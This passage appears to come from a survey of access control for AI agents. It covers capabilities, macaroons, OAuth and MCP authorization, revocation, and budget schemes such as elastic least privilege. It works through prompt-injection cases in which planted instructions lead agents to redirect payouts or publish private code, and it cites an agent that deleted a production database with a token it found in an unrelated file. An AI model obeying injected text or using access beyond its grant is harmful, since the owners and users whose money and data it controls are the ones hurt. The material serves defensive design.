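Capabilities therefore limit what a confused model can affect, but they do not stop it from choosing wrongly within those limits. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so they can only make attacks on it less likely or less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

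David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion, that a model reading information from someone should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the model in the compiler example would lose its reference to STAT as soon as it read the user's code, and a small ordinary program would record the statistics instead. The rule is harder to follow when a task mixes sources, as when an agent reads a stranger's email to update its owner's calendar. Some designs deal with this by separating the plan from the untrusted data.

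### Frameworks that check the tool but not its arguments

Many agents still lack even the part of the protection that carries over. Developers often build agents with frameworks, libraries that connect a model to its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three frameworks in June: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. The title's "capability gates" are lists of the tools an agent may use, not capabilities in the security sense.

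Mellafe Zuvic audited what LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit do between the model's tool call and the action. LangChain looks up the tool by name, generally checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex looks up the tool by name and runs it. Stripe's toolkit restricts which kinds of action an agent can take, and the user can restrict the underlying key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies. By default, none of the three has a fixed rule that checks the actual values and refuses unauthorised calls. Developers can add one, and Mellafe Zuvic describes the gap as a design choice that leaves this work to them, not as a specific vulnerability. The audit did not cover the internal workings of Stripe's remote server.

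In a demonstration with a simulated shop, the model output a call to replace the account that receives the shop's earnings with an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. The account number had the correct form, and the agent was allowed to use the tool. This is the same problem as in the billing file example, with an account number in place of a file name.

Mellafe Zuvic then placed a checker called ScopeGate between the model and the tool. It refuses any tool or value that the operator has not approved and any payment over a set limit, and it requires a key that guards against repeating certain actions. It blocked the same call because the attacker's account was not on the approved list. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was told the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. These tests were small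 and run by the checker's own author. Even a short checker can contain a serious mistake, and an earlier version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number".

The approved list must come from a source the model cannot influence, or an injected instruction could change both the list and the call. This is easy for a shop with one bank account, but an agent that pays new suppliers needs a person or another trusted process to approve each new account.

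Models vary widely in how often they attempt such calls. In a related test by Mellafe Zuvic, the injected instructions presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for fifteen leading models. One leading model never attempted it, but the test covered only one author's attacks, and a new attack might succeed.

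The default runtime in *Delegation Without Trust*, which failed against all four threats, had a similar weakness. It gave the main agent one broad credential and passed that credential unchanged to every tool and helper agent, so what was permitted depended on the agent's own reasoning.

### Passing explicit references to agent-written code

A developer can also remove the dangerous argument altogether. Cloudflare, which runs other companies' programs on its servers, offers a service built this way, introduced in Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* (September 2025). The model writes a short program that calls the tools, instead of calling them one at a time, and Cloudflare runs the program in a sandbox with no internet access. A supervising program outside the sandbox gives the model's program "bindings", objects that represent the tools. The supervisor keeps the API keys, so the model's code cannot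 leak them.

Cloudflare's *Bindings* gives the example of an agent that may post to one chat room. The supervisor creates an object for that room, with the room's name, the key and the agent's display name already set, and gives the sandbox a reference to the object. The agent's code can then call `post("Hello!")` on it. The function has no argument for the room, so the code cannot post to a different one. The reference has no global name, and code can get it only if other code passes it on. In terms of the four rules, the supervisor endows the sandbox with the reference when it creates the sandbox.

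A payout tool could work the same way, with the shop's bank account fixed inside it and no account argument for the model to fill in. In the simplest case, this would serve the same purpose as ScopeGate's approved list.

This became more practical as sandboxes became faster and smaller. Varda, Pai and Gupta report in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that a sandbox starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, so a developer can create a new one for every piece of code and discard it afterwards. Each piece of code can then be a separate subject with its own references. They also argue that writing a small set of allowed functions is easier than filtering web requests, because a filter has to understand every part of a request that might matter. They acknowledge that security bugs are more common in this kind of sandbox than in the software that separates virtual machines,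 which is why Cloudflare adds further layers of protection.

The protection this design offers still depends on how developers use it. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers*, if a developer leaves out the network setting, the sandbox inherits its parent's network access, which is usually the whole internet. This goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults. The higher-level Code Mode servers, however, block direct network access by default.

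A reference can also be too broad. In one pattern for large services, the agent's code receives a function that sends an authenticated request to any address within the service. The code never sees the key, but it may be able to do everything the key allows, including deletion. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* tells developers that "Code execution does not replace authorization" and that they must enforce permissions in the code that handles each request. InfoQ (2026) described a newer Cloudflare product whose "Gatekeepers" enforce some permissions, for example by limiting access to chosen resources and hiding sensitive database columns.

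Even if an agent holds only narrow references, the model still chooses which one to use. If an agent can use both Alice's chat room and Bob's, an injected instruction could lead it to post Alice's messages in Bob's room. Separate sandboxes for the two rooms would not necessarily prevent this, because the model can copy text from the first sandbox's output into the program it writes for the second.

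## Passing on, narrowing and withdrawing authority

Agents often divide their work among sub-agents. A main agent preparing a software release might have one sub-agent summarise the open issues and another write the announcement. Each sub-agent needs only part of the main agent's authority, and the owner may want to withdraw that part before the work is finished. The problem is much older than agents. In a 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell emphasised the conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later.

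### Forwarders

Capabilities seem hard to withdraw because if Alice gives Bob a reference to Carol, only Bob can remove it. Miller and colleagues quote researchers who concluded that capability systems could not revoke access.

To solve this, Alice keeps the reference to Carol to herself and creates two small linked objects, F and R. She gives Bob a reference to F and keeps R. Anything Bob sends to F goes through R to Carol, so Bob can use F as if it were Carol. To revoke Bob's access, Alice tells R to stop forwarding. R then drops its reference to Carol, and Bob can no longer reach her through F, even though he still holds it.

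When Alice revokes Bob's access, anyone he shared it with also loses it. Bob never had a reference to Carol, so he could only give his friend Ted a reference to F, which stops working for both of them at the same moment. Alice doesn't need to know that Ted exists. Miller and colleagues credit Redell with this method and note that later capability systems made it fast by caching the result of following a chain of forwarders.

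A forwarder can also be selective. If F passes on read requests and drops write requests, Bob has a narrower form of Alice's access. Security engineers call this attenuation. Cloudflare's chat-room object, which can post to only one room, works the same way.

Alan Karp, who was advising a standards group on delegation between agents, wrote in a mailing-list post, *Comparing capability systems* (2026), that forwarders always work but raise concerns about cost, performance and resilience. It is also hard to know in advance which forwarders an agent will need, because the agent works out its plan as it goes. Karp adds that an agent might be able to write its own. The risk of this is limited, since a badly written forwarder can give away only authority that the agent already has.

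### Macaroons

A forwarder must keep running and every request must pass through it, which is awkward when the parties belong to different companies. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) puts the restrictions in the credential instead. A macaroon is a token for a particular service that any holder can narrow without contacting the service.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a keyed hash function that turns a key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the key. Suppose a site that hosts code issues a macaroon and keeps a secret key K for it. The signatures are:

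```
S0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
S1 = HMAC(S0, "repository A only")
S2 = HMAC(S1, "read only")
S3 = HMAC(S2, "before 15:00")
```

The macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions added so far (called "caveats") and only the latest signature. Each signature is the key for the next one, so a holder with S1 can add "read only" and compute S2. Removing "read only" would require S1, which someone who receives only S2 cannot work out from it. Changing the wording of a restriction also fails, because the site would compute a different signature. Adding a looser restriction has no effect, because the site requires all of them to hold. For example, adding "before 18:00" after "before 15:00" leaves the deadline at 15:00.

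Suppose the site gives a programmer's software the macaroon ending in S0, which covers the programmer's whole account. The software adds "repository A only" and gives the result to the main agent. When the main agent assigns a sub-agent to summarise the open issues, the program around the main agent adds "read only" and "before 15:00" and gives the sub-agent the macaroon ending in S3. Neither step involves the site. When the sub-agent requests the issues, the site uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain, compares the final value with S3 and checks the request against each restriction.

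If a planted instruction leads the sub-agent to try to read a private repository or open a pull request, the site will reject the request. But the sub-agent's summary goes back to the main agent, which can write to repository A. If the summary still contains the instruction, the main agent may do what the sub-agent could not.

Macaroons can also require proof from someone other than the service. For example, the site could accept a request only if it comes with a fresh statement from a separate approval service. Birgisson and colleagues regard these third-party caveats as their main innovation and suggest using them for logins, audits and virus scans. They can also implement separation of privilege for an agent. Its macaroon for making payments could require the owner's new approval each time.

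Like an API token, a macaroon is a string that anyone can copy and use, so the program around the model should store it where the model cannot read it. Requiring requests to come from a particular network address or device can make a stolen copy less useful. Only the service holding K can verify a macaroon, so an intermediary cannot tell whether the one it receives is genuine. Some later designs use public-key signatures, which anyone can check. One is Biscuits, a token format that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends along with macaroons for decentralised networks of agents.

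Macaroons are simple and fast, but few services accept them. Madden (2024) lists reasons not to use them, including that they have no formal standard and that few people like the library that serves as the unofficial standard.

### OAuth tokens and token exchange

Most services instead use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without the user's password. The user approves the application's request at an authorization server, which issues an access token with certain scopes. The application then sends this token with each request to the service.

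An agent cannot narrow an OAuth token by itself. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol for agents, points out that only the authorization server can narrow the scopes. In practice, this means using token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2020. The main agent's program sends its token to the authorization server and asks for another to give to the sub-agent. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's access design published by Cloudflare, explains that the new token can be limited to certain scopes, a certain resource or a certain audience (the service that should accept it).

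Macaroons guarantee mathematically that a derived token is no broader than the original. With token exchange, this depends on the authorization server's policy, and the server must be reachable whenever one agent delegates to another. But a central server can refuse a delegation that breaks company rules, and it has a record of which tokens exist.

Sources disagree about whether token exchange keeps a record of who delegated to whom. According to *AIP*, the new token has no record of the original chain. Silverlock describes a field called `act` that identifies the current actor and can also contain earlier ones. Silverlock is right about the standard, but servers do not have to include earlier actors, so *AIP*'s criticism is probably fair for many real systems. Even a complete record is only for auditing. Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must ignore the earlier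 actors and consider only the current one.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next. Authorization is optional in the protocol. The rules in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) apply to tool servers that agents reach over the web. Servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the computer's environment.

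The client, the program that connects the agent to the tool server, normally first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and should name the scopes that the request needs. The client then finds the authorization server and opens a browser window where the user can approve access. When the client requests a token, it must identify the tool server the token is for, and each tool server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A malicious calendar server that receives a token therefore cannot use it to read the user's files through another server that follows this rule.

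If the tool server does not name any scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. The list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic functions need, but a careless server operator can list more and cause every client to request too much.

An agent may also discover partway through a task that it needs more access. The server refuses the request and names the missing scope, and the client returns to the authorization server for a new token. Model Context Protocol tells clients to request all their previously requested scopes along with the new ones, since the new token might otherwise lack a permission that another operation needs. This is convenient, but a token tends to accumulate permissions during a long task. An agent that needed to write one file in the morning may still be able to write files in the afternoon, when it is reading email from strangers.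 Silverlock would let agents gain access this way only up to a limit fixed at the start of the task.

The July version also removed sessions, which had let a server recognise which requests belonged together. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a "handle", which the agent sends back as an ordinary tool argument. A model may mix up two handles, or an injected instruction may supply a different one. The server should therefore use the token to check whether the caller is allowed to use the handle.

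### The user's identity or the agent's own

In the GitHub example, the coding assistant used its owner's token. This is simple to set up, but GitHub cannot easily distinguish the assistant's actions from the owner's.

An agent can instead have its own account and its own row in the access matrix. Logs then show what the agent did, and an administrator can cut off its access without affecting anyone else's. However, the agent can then become a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. If a company's reporting agent can read the revenue database with its own account, an employee who cannot read the database may be able to get the figures by asking the agent.

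A better token identifies both the user and the agent, and the service allows only actions that both are permitted to take. Silverlock also limits permissions by task. When a task starts, the system takes the permissions in an approved template for that kind of task and removes any that the user or the agent lacks. The agent then receives a credential that identifies the agent, the user it is acting for and the task. Delegating to a sub-agent in the same way can only remove permissions.

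*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a similar combination by extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records the authority the user has delegated to the agent. A service can then check who is responsible for an action and whether the agent may take it.

Limiting an agent's authority is harder when a team shares the agent. Silverlock describes a team in which Alice can see revenue data and Bob cannot. Their agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice may read, and then Bob asks it a question. The agent could use only what both can see, but this would make it less useful to both. Working separately for each person would lose the shared context that made it useful to the team. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that solves the whole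 problem.

Official standards are only beginning to cover agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on how to apply existing identity standards to agents in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. At the IETF, a draft called AAuth would give each running copy of an agent its own identity and let services approve requests later, when the user is available. The draft is still a work in progress, and its ninth revision came out in July.

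The roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026), updated in November, acknowledges the same gap, saying that authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". But the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is absent, or one that creates sub-agents that should have less authority than it has. Many existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. The maintainers plan to adopt token exchange and other existing standards, but describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a firm commitment.

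### Checking a chain of agents

When a sub-agent delegates to another sub-agent, the service at the end of the chain needs to check that every step was legitimate. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and described five layers: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. They want people to be able to trace every important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within the authority that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. Real delegations can branch, merge or pass between equals, so the layers do not always form a simple chain.

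Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) builds on macaroons. As *AIP* describes it, the paper proposes "Delegation Capability Tokens", which one agent would narrow before passing them to another. *CAPMAS* (2026) also uses macaroons between agents, because contacting a central identity server at every step would create a bottleneck. It also raises the problem of translating a plain-language request into restrictions before the agent can add them. Macaroons can easily enforce "repository A only", but they can't determine whether the task also needs repository B.

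*AgentCap* (2026) has each agent sign the authority it passes on. The verifier starts with the last agent and works back to the original token. At each step it checks that the signature is valid, that the authority did not grow, and that nobody has revoked it. The system treats a request that would widen authority as malformed. Administrators can specify which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times. The verifier never relies on an earlier result, following Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks.

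Longer chains also give more agents a chance to misread the task. A valid chain proves that each agent was entitled to grant the authority it passed on, but not that the last agent is doing what the user wanted.

### Delays in revoking access

How quickly an owner can withdraw access depends on the kind of credential:

| | What ends access early | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forwarder** | its creator switches it off | the time the message takes to arrive |
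| **Macaroon** | the service rejects its identifier, or it can no longer get a proof it requires | the service accepting an old proof |
| **OAuth token** | the authorization server revokes it | a service that doesn't check with the authorization server |

Every macaroon derived from the same original has the same identifier, so rejecting that identifier cuts off the main agent and all its sub-agents. To cut off only one sub-agent, the owner needs a restriction specific to that sub-agent, such as a requirement for proof from an approval service, which can stop issuing it. Birgisson and colleagues also suggest making macaroons that last only seconds.

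Some OAuth tokens contain everything a service needs to check them, so the service can accept them without contacting the authorization server. This is fast, but the service may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. A service can also check a token properly once and then fail to check it again. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, cite a flaw in GitLab, another code-hosting site, that let long-lived connections keep accepting tokens after their owners had revoked them. For A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other, they propose that tokens for sensitive actions such as payments last between 30 seconds and 5 minutes.

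Macaroons are attractive mainly because agents can delegate without contacting anyone, but reliable revocation requires the service to get recent information from somewhere. A design like *AgentCap*'s, which checks every step for revocation each time, probably loses some of the speed gained from offline delegation. That seems worthwhile for payments and deletions, but a short expiry time is probably enough for reading public documentation.

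Fast revocation still cannot undo what an agent has already done. If Bob has copied Carol's data, switching off the forwarder does not remove his copy. Revoking a token mid-task can also cause harm, for instance by leaving a database half converted.

### Tokens kept by tool servers

A tool server often needs access to another service. For example, a server that gives agents access to a company's files may need a credential for the cloud provider that stores them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the tool server from forwarding the token it received from the agent's client, although that would be the simplest design. The tool server must get a separate token from the other service's authorization server.

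The rule keeps each token within one service, but it means that the tool server may hold tokens for many users. An attacker who breaks into it can take tokens from its storage or logs and make requests that look legitimate. The tool server also still has a valid token for the cloud provider after the user disconnects the agent, which the user may not realise. To withdraw all access, the user has to revoke both grants. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that these relationships can extend across several organisations, which makes it harder to know where all the tokens are.

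The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage from theft. Another defence is DPoP, an IETF standard that ties a token to a secret key held by the client. Each request must include fresh proof that the sender has the key, so a thief can't use the token alone. The proof covers the request's address and type, but not its contents. Silverlock therefore requires the program around the model to approve a complete, fixed request and then send exactly that one. Otherwise, someone could change the amount of a payment after the check. DPoP also offers little protection if an attacker controls the tool server and can use both the token and the key.

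### Resources an agent acquires while working

Creating an object in the object-capability model cannot increase anyone's authority. However, an agent that rents a server or opens an account with a cloud service may gain access it did not have before, because the provider decides what access comes with it.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe a task in which an agent may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The agent orders the right product from the right company, the payment goes through, and the provider confirms delivery. But the computer comes with an administrator's credential and can reach outside networks. Every check on the purchase still succeeds because none of them covers what the agent received.

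A spending limit can fail in other ways too. An agent allowed only one helper could sign up for four free ones under four aliases. It could also buy a service, keep the credential and get a refund, which would restore its budget without removing the access.

Zhu and Wang propose putting every new resource into quarantine. A separate program, the broker, receives whatever the provider returns and keeps it away from the agent. The system then queries the provider to find out what the resource can do and compares this with the task's limits, taking into account everything else the agent has acquired. A rule might allow the agent to read sensitive data or publish to the web, but not both. If the resource passes, the agent gets a handle that works only through the broker, but never receives the underlying credential. If the provider's answer is unclear, the resource stays in quarantine.

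The design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of actions that the researchers prepared and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, none of 16 unsafe attempts started an unauthorised container. The tests cover only cases the researchers thought of. Their proofs also assume that every acquisition goes through the broker and that the system can recognise when two accounts belong to the same agent, which may be difficult in practice.

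Large cloud providers already offer part of this protection. Amazon's cloud service, for example, separates permission to start a computer from permission to give that computer a particular role, so an administrator can let an agent do the first but not the second. But many smaller services display an API key on a web page when someone signs up. If the agent can open that page in its own browser, the agent gets the key before any broker can inspect it.

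## Time limits and budgets on authority

A token that lets an agent read a customer database usually lets it read any number of records at any time until the token expires. The owner can limit how long the agent has access by granting a lease, which ends automatically at a set time. The owner can also limit how much the agent uses that access by setting a budget, which runs down with each use or each minute. Researchers first developed such budgets for human users.

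### Risk tokens for classified documents

The Washington Times (2004) reported a 2004 finding by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, that the government's rules for protecting secrets were so rigid that military staff worked around them. Some gave documents too low a classification so they could carry them between meetings more easily.

JASON also disagreed with the classification system's aim of minimising risk. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), it wanted to raise risk to its "tolerable maximum". The panel thought the country should decide how many secret documents it could accept losing in a year, then share information freely up to that limit. Least privilege, by contrast, would withhold unneeded access even where the organisation could safely give it.

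JASON proposed measuring the risk in tokens. Parkinson and colleagues explain that one token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for a day. Riskier access, such as a paper copy, would require more tokens, so people would have a reason to choose the screen. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) describe in *Trading in Risk* how an organisation could then limit the total harm it accepted by limiting the number of tokens, which it cannot do by checking one document at a time.

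Someone still has to decide who gets the tokens. JASON suggested that managers pass them down and consider requests for more. Molloy and colleagues proposed an internal market, which balanced risk and benefit better than central allocation in their simulations. They acknowledged that employees might hoard tokens and that a spy might buy them with outside money. They also argued that the limit holds even if the risk estimates are wrong, but it limits only the number of tokens used, not the damage. If documents are ten times as dangerous as estimated, using the whole budget can do ten times the damage.

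### Budgets for hospital staff

Hospitals often use role-based access control, which grants permissions through roles such as nurse or doctor. But a doctor may urgently need a record in a situation no administrator anticipated, so many hospitals let staff override a refusal. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which staff used the override to open 54% of active records in one month, too many exceptions for anyone to realistically audit.

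Salim's 2012 thesis, *Approaches to access control under uncertainty*, suggested giving each user a budget in an invented currency. The 2013 paper combined this with roles. The price of an action starts from the most damage its misuse could cause. If each leaked record would bring a fine of 2 units, a query that returns up to ten records costs 20 units, and one that returns up to a hundred costs 200. The same action costs more through a more powerful role, which encourages users to leave that role switched off.

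Users can also buy access outside their roles at a higher price. In one example, an intern with 200 units for the week spends 35 on an action that would cost 7 for someone with the right role. The hospital can forbid a combination of roles by making the price infinite. A nurse who tries to copy the whole database, or a thief with the nurse's password, can copy only as many records as the budget covers.

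Salim and colleagues had not yet tested the model on people, and they expected difficulties. Staff would have to weigh each access against what they might need later, and some might avoid opening records they needed for their work. Others might rush to spend their remaining budget before it expired. Administrators would have to price every task and estimate how often people performed it. A high price might also reveal that a record belonged to someone famous and tempt staff to look. The hospital could hide the prices and budgets, but staff would then have no reason to choose the lower-priced option.

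Parkinson and colleagues argue that some of these problems are smaller for agents. Software can consider a price for every action without getting tired, and a budget that refills continuously has no final day on which to spend the remainder. Platforms already sort operations into classes such as read and write, which makes pricing easier. However, the threat of an audit was supposed to make staff careful with their budgets, and it does not deter an agent, so a separate program has to enforce the limit. Prices can still reveal which files are sensitive, and an injected instruction could tell the agent to look for the expensive ones.

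### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", a budget for agents. Each agent has a *baseline*, a small amount of authority that it always holds without drawing on its budget. It can request more within an *envelope* set by its owner, and anything beyond the envelope requires a policy change. The organisation also sets a *ceiling*, which lists operations and combinations that the agent may never have, whatever its budget. An ordinary program called the issuer applies these rules and gives out short-lived credentials.

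The ceiling includes Meta's "Rule of Two", which forbids an agent session from combining all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to make changes or send data out. The issuer records which of the three the session has acquired. Each stays on the record even after the agent gives up the access that brought it, because the model may still have the text it read.

The issuer grants all access beyond the baseline as a lease. Each permission has a "power", with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The steep scale follows work such as *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026), which gives an irreversible action four times the weight of a reversible one. In the proposal's example, the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the power, so the agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission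 for up to 20. The agent can give up a permission early. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all access beyond the baseline at once.

The agent pays for each minute that it holds extra authority, whether or not it uses it:

```
cost per minute = s × (h1 × w1 + h2 × w2 + ...)

s = 1 / (1 − proximity)
```

Each *w* is the power of one extra permission. Proximity is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has, measured for the combination closest to complete. Under the Rule of Two, the multiplier *s* is 1.5 for a session with one of the three properties and 3 for a session with two. With all three, *s* would be infinite, but the issuer refuses such a request before it calculates a price. A permission that brings in a new property can therefore raise the price of every permission the agent already holds.

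Each *h* is a surcharge for repeated requests. It starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made other requests recently, including ones the issuer refused. A burst of requests therefore raises the surcharge, which falls again over time.

The budget refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. The issuer grants a request only if the current budget would last for a set period (ten minutes in the example) at the new rate of use. Otherwise the issuer asks the owner, who can approve extra budget that the agent can use only for the approved access. Sub-agents share their parent's budget and session record, so an agent cannot get a new budget by creating a sub-agent.

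These rules limit the total extra authority that an agent can hold between times *t0* and *t1*:

```
∫ e(t) dt  ≤  b(t0) + r × (t1 − t0) + top-ups
```

Here *e(t)* is the combined power of the extra permissions at time *t*, *b(t0)* is the budget at the start and *r* is the refill rate. The limit holds because the multipliers *s* and *h* are never less than 1, so each minute uses at least *e(t)* units of the budget. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 units a minute, the total for an hour is at most 900 units. If both multipliers stayed at 1, 900 units would cover 15 read permissions for the whole hour.

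This limit does not depend on the model's behaviour. It is essentially the one Salim and colleagues had for hospital staff, applied to time instead of individual actions. The multipliers add no guarantee of their own, but they make an agent use up its budget faster as it approaches a forbidden combination.

### Fixing a build and resisting an injection

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the rules with a coding agent whose user owns a public repository (A), contributes to another (D), and has 48 private ones. The agent's baseline lets it read issues on A and D. Anyone can write those issues, so each session already has the "untrusted input" property. The envelope covers reading and writing code in all 50 repositories and opening pull requests. They chose the parameters for illustration and produced the figures with a short simulation, so the results demonstrate the arithmetic, not how a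 real agent would behave.

The user first asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. The agent requests permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it has found the problem and asks to write as well. Writing to a public repository adds the "outside channel" property, so *s* doubles to 3 and the total rate rises to about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes in another six minutes and gives up both permissions, having used 93 units.

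If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have spent 240 units. Requesting both at the start but releasing them after 12 minutes would have used 144 units, so about two thirds of the saving comes from releasing permissions early. The saving depends on the agent paying attention to prices, and researchers have not yet established whether agents do.

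Later, the user asks for a summary of the issues in D, and one of them contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent complies and requests read access to a new private repository each minute. Access to the first uses 3.5 units of the budget a minute, slightly more than it would have without the requests during the build fix. By the time the agent has access to eight, they use 49.3 units a minute together. The budget can't cover a ninth for ten minutes, so the issuer refers the request to the owner and adds the agent's next 21 requests to the same question. The owner sees that an agent summarising issues has requested access to 22 more private repositories.

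About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight, having held each for 11 to 18 minutes. Before then, the agent tries to publish the code by opening a pull request on D, but the issuer refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination. The issuer refuses again after the agent has lost access to the private repositories, because the session record still includes sensitive data.

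The ceiling therefore prevents publication, while the budget limits how many repositories the agent can read and for how long. The ceiling would also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception or a trusted process cleaned the material first.

### Assumptions and the limits of exposure

The guarantees depend on four assumptions:

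- Every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer.
- The baseline itself does not break the ceiling.
- Someone has correctly labelled which permissions involve untrusted input, sensitive data or an outside channel.
- Credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can revoke them early within a known delay.

Parkinson and colleagues say the most demanding requirement is that every route pass through the issuer. The issuer can count only the permissions it has granted, but the agent may have much more authority than that. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. An issuer that did not know about that token could neither count its use against the agent's budget nor withdraw it. A tool server that keeps its own credentials creates the same problem.

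If someone wrongly labels a tool as having no outside channel, the agent could use it to publish private data without exceeding the ceiling as the issuer understands it. Delays in revocation are less serious because the agent keeps the extra authority only until the revocation takes effect.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the budget limits exposure (how much authority the agent holds and for how long) but not harm. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a disclosure can take only seconds. In the injection example, the eight repositories add up to about 116 minutes of access. Cutting each lease to one minute would reduce the total to eight minutes, but the agent might still have time to read every important file. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that anything irreversible either fall under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

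### Charging for what agents do

A budget can instead limit the effects of an agent's actions. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) considers a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each can place orders of up to $50,000, but the company does not want more than $250,000 at risk in a day. If a supplier announces that prices are about to rise, all fifty may sensibly buy at the same time. Every order passes its own check, but together they put far more than $250,000 at risk.

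Under this proposal, all the agents draw on a shared budget. A program outside the agents charges the budget for the loss that would remain from each order after any cancellation or refund. That loss is uncertain, so the program uses an estimate that the real loss should exceed only 5% of the time. In the simulation, this estimate was 52% of an order's value, although the average loss was 25%. The program reserves the charge before the order goes out and refuses the order if the charge would take the company over its limit.

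When only individual orders were checked, the company exceeded its limit in all 300 simulated runs and put 2.4 times the permitted amount at risk on average. With a thousand agents, this rose to 48 times. The shared budget kept every run within the limit, but it let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and once it was spent, ordinary orders had to wait for the next period. Stopping all purchases after losses appeared worked less well than the budget, even when losses were detected instantly. When detection was delayed, it allowed 2.2 times the permitted amount.

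Splitting a large payment into small ones did not get around the budget, because the program counted the amount at risk rather than the number of payments. A limit on the number of calls would not have this property. In one simulated attack, individual checks let through the full $1.5 million, while the shared budget let through $459,000.

These results depend on correct prices. When the charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. In another test, the event that caused the rush also made orders harder to cancel, so the company recovered 25% of their value on average instead of 75%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the program's own accounts showed nothing wrong. Mohammadi's guarantee therefore limits the charges, but it limits actual losses only if the prices are right. The argument that risk tokens work even when the risk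 estimates are wrong has the same weakness.

Agents may often fail together in this way. In records from AgentDojo, a single planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84% of the affected runs on average, even though the agents had different tasks.

Some payment protocols for agents offer a simpler budget called a spending mandate, in which the owner authorises an agent to pay up to a set sum. Money is easy to count, so nobody has to estimate a price. Mohammadi notes that credit-card limits work because they cover one known unit, whereas agents can also delete or disclose data. Fifty separate mandates would not solve the purchasing problem unless the agents also shared a total limit. A mandate also does not control what the money buys, as with the over-privileged computer in Zhu and Wang's example.

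### Harms that a budget can limit

Budgets are most useful against harm that builds up through many similar actions, such as copying thousands of patient records or placing hundreds of small orders. The organisation can count these actions and decide in advance how many it can tolerate. Like a permission check, the limit applies regardless of the agent's reason for acting.

A single serious action is harder to limit. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a one-minute lease on the token would still have allowed it. A budget for effects could have stopped it, but only if someone had assigned the loss of a production database a value above the remaining balance. The agent could then never delete the database without approval, which a simple prohibition would also ensure. Leaks are especially difficult to value. A hospital can count each record against the budget, but one record may matter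 far more than a thousand others, and a published secret can't be made private again.

Budgets also don't prevent harm from actions within the baseline, because those actions don't count against the budget. They can also let an attacker who cannot steal anything stop legitimate work by using up the budget. Stopped work is usually better than theft, although in a hospital a refusal at the wrong moment could injure someone.

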